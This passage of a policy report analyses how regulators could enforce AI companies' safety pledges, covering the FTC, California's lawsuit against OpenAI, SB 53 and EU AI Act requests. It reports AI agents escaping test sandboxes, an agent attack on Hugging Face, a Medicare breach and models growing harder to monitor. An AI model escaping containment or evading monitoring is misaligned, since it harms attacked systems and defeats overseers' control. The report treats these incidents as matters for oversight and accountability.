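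It is also unclear how far the FTC will go. Engadget notes that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. President Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a "hoax". Even so, the FTC issued the subpoenas after Trump praised the companies' plan to police themselves.

### Could the FTC enforce the White House accord?

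The companies that signed the national accord of September 2026 promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. A promise can mislead customers even if nobody could sue for breach of it, so Trump's description of the accord as "morally" binding does little to settle whether breaking it would violate section 5 of the FTC Act.

The first dates that the companies agreed with the government fall on 31 December. Suppose that three signatories reach January 2027 in different positions:

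| Company | What it has done | What it tells customers | Is the claim deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hired no auditor | "An independent auditor checks our controls" | Almost certainly, if customers care about it |
| B | Hired an auditor to review only its written policies | "Our controls are independently audited" | Possibly, because customers may think that the auditor tested them |
| C | Hired no auditor | Nothing beyond the accord | Hard to prove |

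Company A has made a false statement about the present, which is the easiest kind to prove. Company B's statement is literally defensible, but the FTC judges the overall impression a statement gives. A customer might reasonably assume from Company B's statement that someone had tried to defeat the controls.

Company C has broken its promise most plainly, but it would be the hardest for the FTC to act against. The agency would have to rely on the accord itself, which is hedged. The company could quote the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who told reporters that the accord "sets forth expectations" and that its commitments were voluntary. It could also argue that no customer chose its product because of a document signed at the White House.

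Consumer-protection law works best against companies that advertise their pledges. It gives companies a reason to keep their pledges, but also to stop publicizing them.

### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own states' laws, and California's moved faster than the FTC, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers illegal, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

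The fraud allegation closely resembles a charge of breaking a pledge. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The state's announcement cites at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during tests, but does not mention the Seoul commitments or any other pledge. California is suing over what OpenAI told the public, and the case does not depend on whether a government had asked for those assurances.

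OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to reports the company had published and safeguards it had strengthened since July. Neither reply fully answers the fraud allegation. Other companies may have the same problem without having described their safeguards in the same way. Disclosures made after the attack can't correct what people believed before it, though they could still influence what a judge orders.

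California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than a fixed fine. The case also carries some risk for the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

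Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it. If granted, the injunction would impose something close to the halt in paragraph IV of the Seoul text, but a judge rather than the company would decide when it applied. At least eight other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, but those suits have little to do with the pledges.

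All of these claims are still allegations. But California's case is the most important test so far of whether a developer can be liable for general assurances about safety, because nearly every signatory has given such assurances.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A case under it starts from the company's own safety framework, whereas a deception case starts from what customers believed. The law applies mainly to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have signed a pledge.

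A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any resulting updates, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles the Seoul clause under which approaches "may evolve". In both cases nobody has to approve the reasons, so a developer can lawfully replace a strict promise with a weak one as long as it does so openly.

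The law also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty per violation is less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in late 2026.

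The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance but conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

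OpenAI said it left the safeguards out because the model couldn't work independently for long periods. The Midas Project doubted this reason, and OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project also argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release rather than in the accompanying report.

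OpenAI may avoid a penalty even if its critics are right about the wording. If it sincerely read its framework in the narrower way, it could invoke the good-faith exemption against a charge of making misleading statements. The exemption would not cover a failure to follow the framework, where the dispute would be about what the document required. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding against OpenAI under SB 53 is known.

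The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He slightly understates the law's requirements, since it specifies subjects that a framework must address. But he is right that the company chooses how strict its framework is on those subjects. Vague wording makes a framework easier to obey and harder to enforce in court, just as it makes compliance with the Seoul commitments difficult to judge.

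### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, though not to the public, within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

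Part of this gap comes from the same late amendments, which limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They also removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures. Developers instead send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is evidence that the company no longer sees the law as a serious burden, or would rather have a known rule than a lawsuit like the one that followed. A rule that covered every developer would also make OpenAI's rivals disclose their own escapes.

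The Seoul commitments are broader than SB 53's incident rule. Signatories promised to assess risks before and during training, although only "as appropriate", and the incident rule does not cover much of that period. Replacing the pledge with the statute would therefore lose some of that coverage, even though only the statute carries a penalty.

Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days allowed under California's SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), SB 53 mirrored the bill then awaiting a decision in New York. Illinois's SB 315 is another of these state measures.

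### What the EU can do to a signatory

Breaking the EU Code of Practice is not itself an offence, but it can reveal a breach of the AI Act, which sets the binding duties. Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of general-purpose models, and Article 55 applies to those whose models pose systemic risk.

If a signatory took ten days to report an incident that the Code requires it to report within two, the Commission could not fine it just for missing that deadline, because the Act itself only forbids "undue delay". But the company could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had complied, and it would have to explain why ten days was not an undue delay when it had agreed to two. A non-signatory could defend the same delay without having to explain such an agreement.

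The Commission prefers to start with a conversation. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use stronger measures where these are not enough:

1. request documents and information;
2. request access to a model and evaluate it;
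3. require the provider to reduce a risk;
4. restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled;
5. fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. A company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, according to an explainer on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The 7% of turnover cited in some press reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, is the maximum fine for other breaches of the Act.

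A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, several hundred times the Californian maximum for a single violation. EU regulators can also keep a model off the European market, which could cost a company more than the fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

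The Commission sent two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues, which suggests that cooperating spares a company some formal attention, as the Commission had said signing would. But cooperating is not the same as signing, and the Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether signing had that effect.

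In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models. She called such testing an obligation for very capable models. The Seoul text leaves it optional, and the same companies had promised there only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part.

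On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

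Virkkunen told journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, as in the first weeks after the Medicare breach.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the Commission's action an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that requests for information come first and an investigation is possible later. By late November, the only reported steps against the two companies were requests for information. None of the reports mentions a formal model evaluation or a fine.

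### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission may find the incidents hard to punish, because some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and most of the escapes involved models still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not be applied during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first court battles over the Act.

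The companies can reasonably argue that a model isn't on the market if nobody can buy it. The Commission can reasonably answer that a model attacking European systems has effects there even if it isn't for sale, and that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk would mean little if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over. The companies' argument is harder for a signatory to make if it has already promised, through the Code's safety chapter, to manage risks during development.

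Campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk, whose newsletter the Future of Life Institute publishes, describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories, including Stuart Russell, also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That criticism is sound, because a fine for a false answer deters a company only if someone can find out that it is false.

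### Does legal force help, or do companies promise less?

The case for making commitments legally binding is strongest for the publication of safety frameworks. Most companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework never published one. The Future of Life Institute linked new or updated frameworks at Meta, xAI and three other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. The timing suggests that law prompted at least some of these changes, although the companies were also responding to new models and recent incidents.

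Legal duties may also lead developers to warn governments earlier. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents before making them public. The Australian government, which has no such law, heard about the Medicare breach 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. This comparison is loose because the incidents differ, and the Commission's complaint about learning from the press weakens it further.

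The opposite worry is that companies will promise less once their promises can be used against them. While laws were approaching, companies published more frameworks, often with more detail, but four leading companies weakened their promises to pause.

The law is probably not the main reason these companies weakened their promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made theirs conditional by April 2025, before California passed SB 53. Anthropic dropped most of its duty to pause less than eight weeks after that law took effect. That timing looks more suspicious, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason. However, a company might not admit to legal caution, and the EU's rules were already on the way when all these changes were made.

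A large legal penalty for breaking a promise can discourage a company from making it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a strict promise to pause would bring a company a reputational benefit worth $3 million, and that there is a 20% chance the company will break it and lose $5 million. The expected loss is $1 million, less than the benefit, so the company makes the promise. A legal penalty of $1 million raises the expected loss to $1.2 million (20% of $6 million), and the company still makes the promise. A penalty of $20 million would raise the expected loss to $5 million (20% of $25 million), more than the benefit, so the company would not make the promise.

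Based on these figures, SB 53's maximum penalty is too small to deter a company from making a promise, and may also be too small to make it keep an expensive one. California's lawsuit, which seeks profits, is closer to the larger penalty. If the state wins, lawyers will probably advise developers to say less about their safeguards. Some of the statements developers drop would be empty assurances, and the public would lose little. But specific promises that outsiders can check are the most likely to support a lawsuit, so developers might drop those first.

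Legislators can limit this effect by setting the minimum content themselves. A law that only binds a company to its own framework rewards it for promising little. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what they promise, so a thin framework makes compliance harder to prove. The Act still gives companies wide discretion over what level of risk is acceptable. Neither law requires the unconditional halt that companies accepted at Seoul. OpenAI and Anthropic keep what remains of that promise in their voluntary policies, separate from the documents they write for regulators.

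Some officials who enforce the existing rules think those rules are insufficient. In September 2026 the California Attorney General joined 24 others in asking Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety tests and for government-led investigations of incidents, with direct access to companies' records. Such access would address a weakness shared by the FTC, California and the Commission, which have all had to begin by asking the companies what happened.
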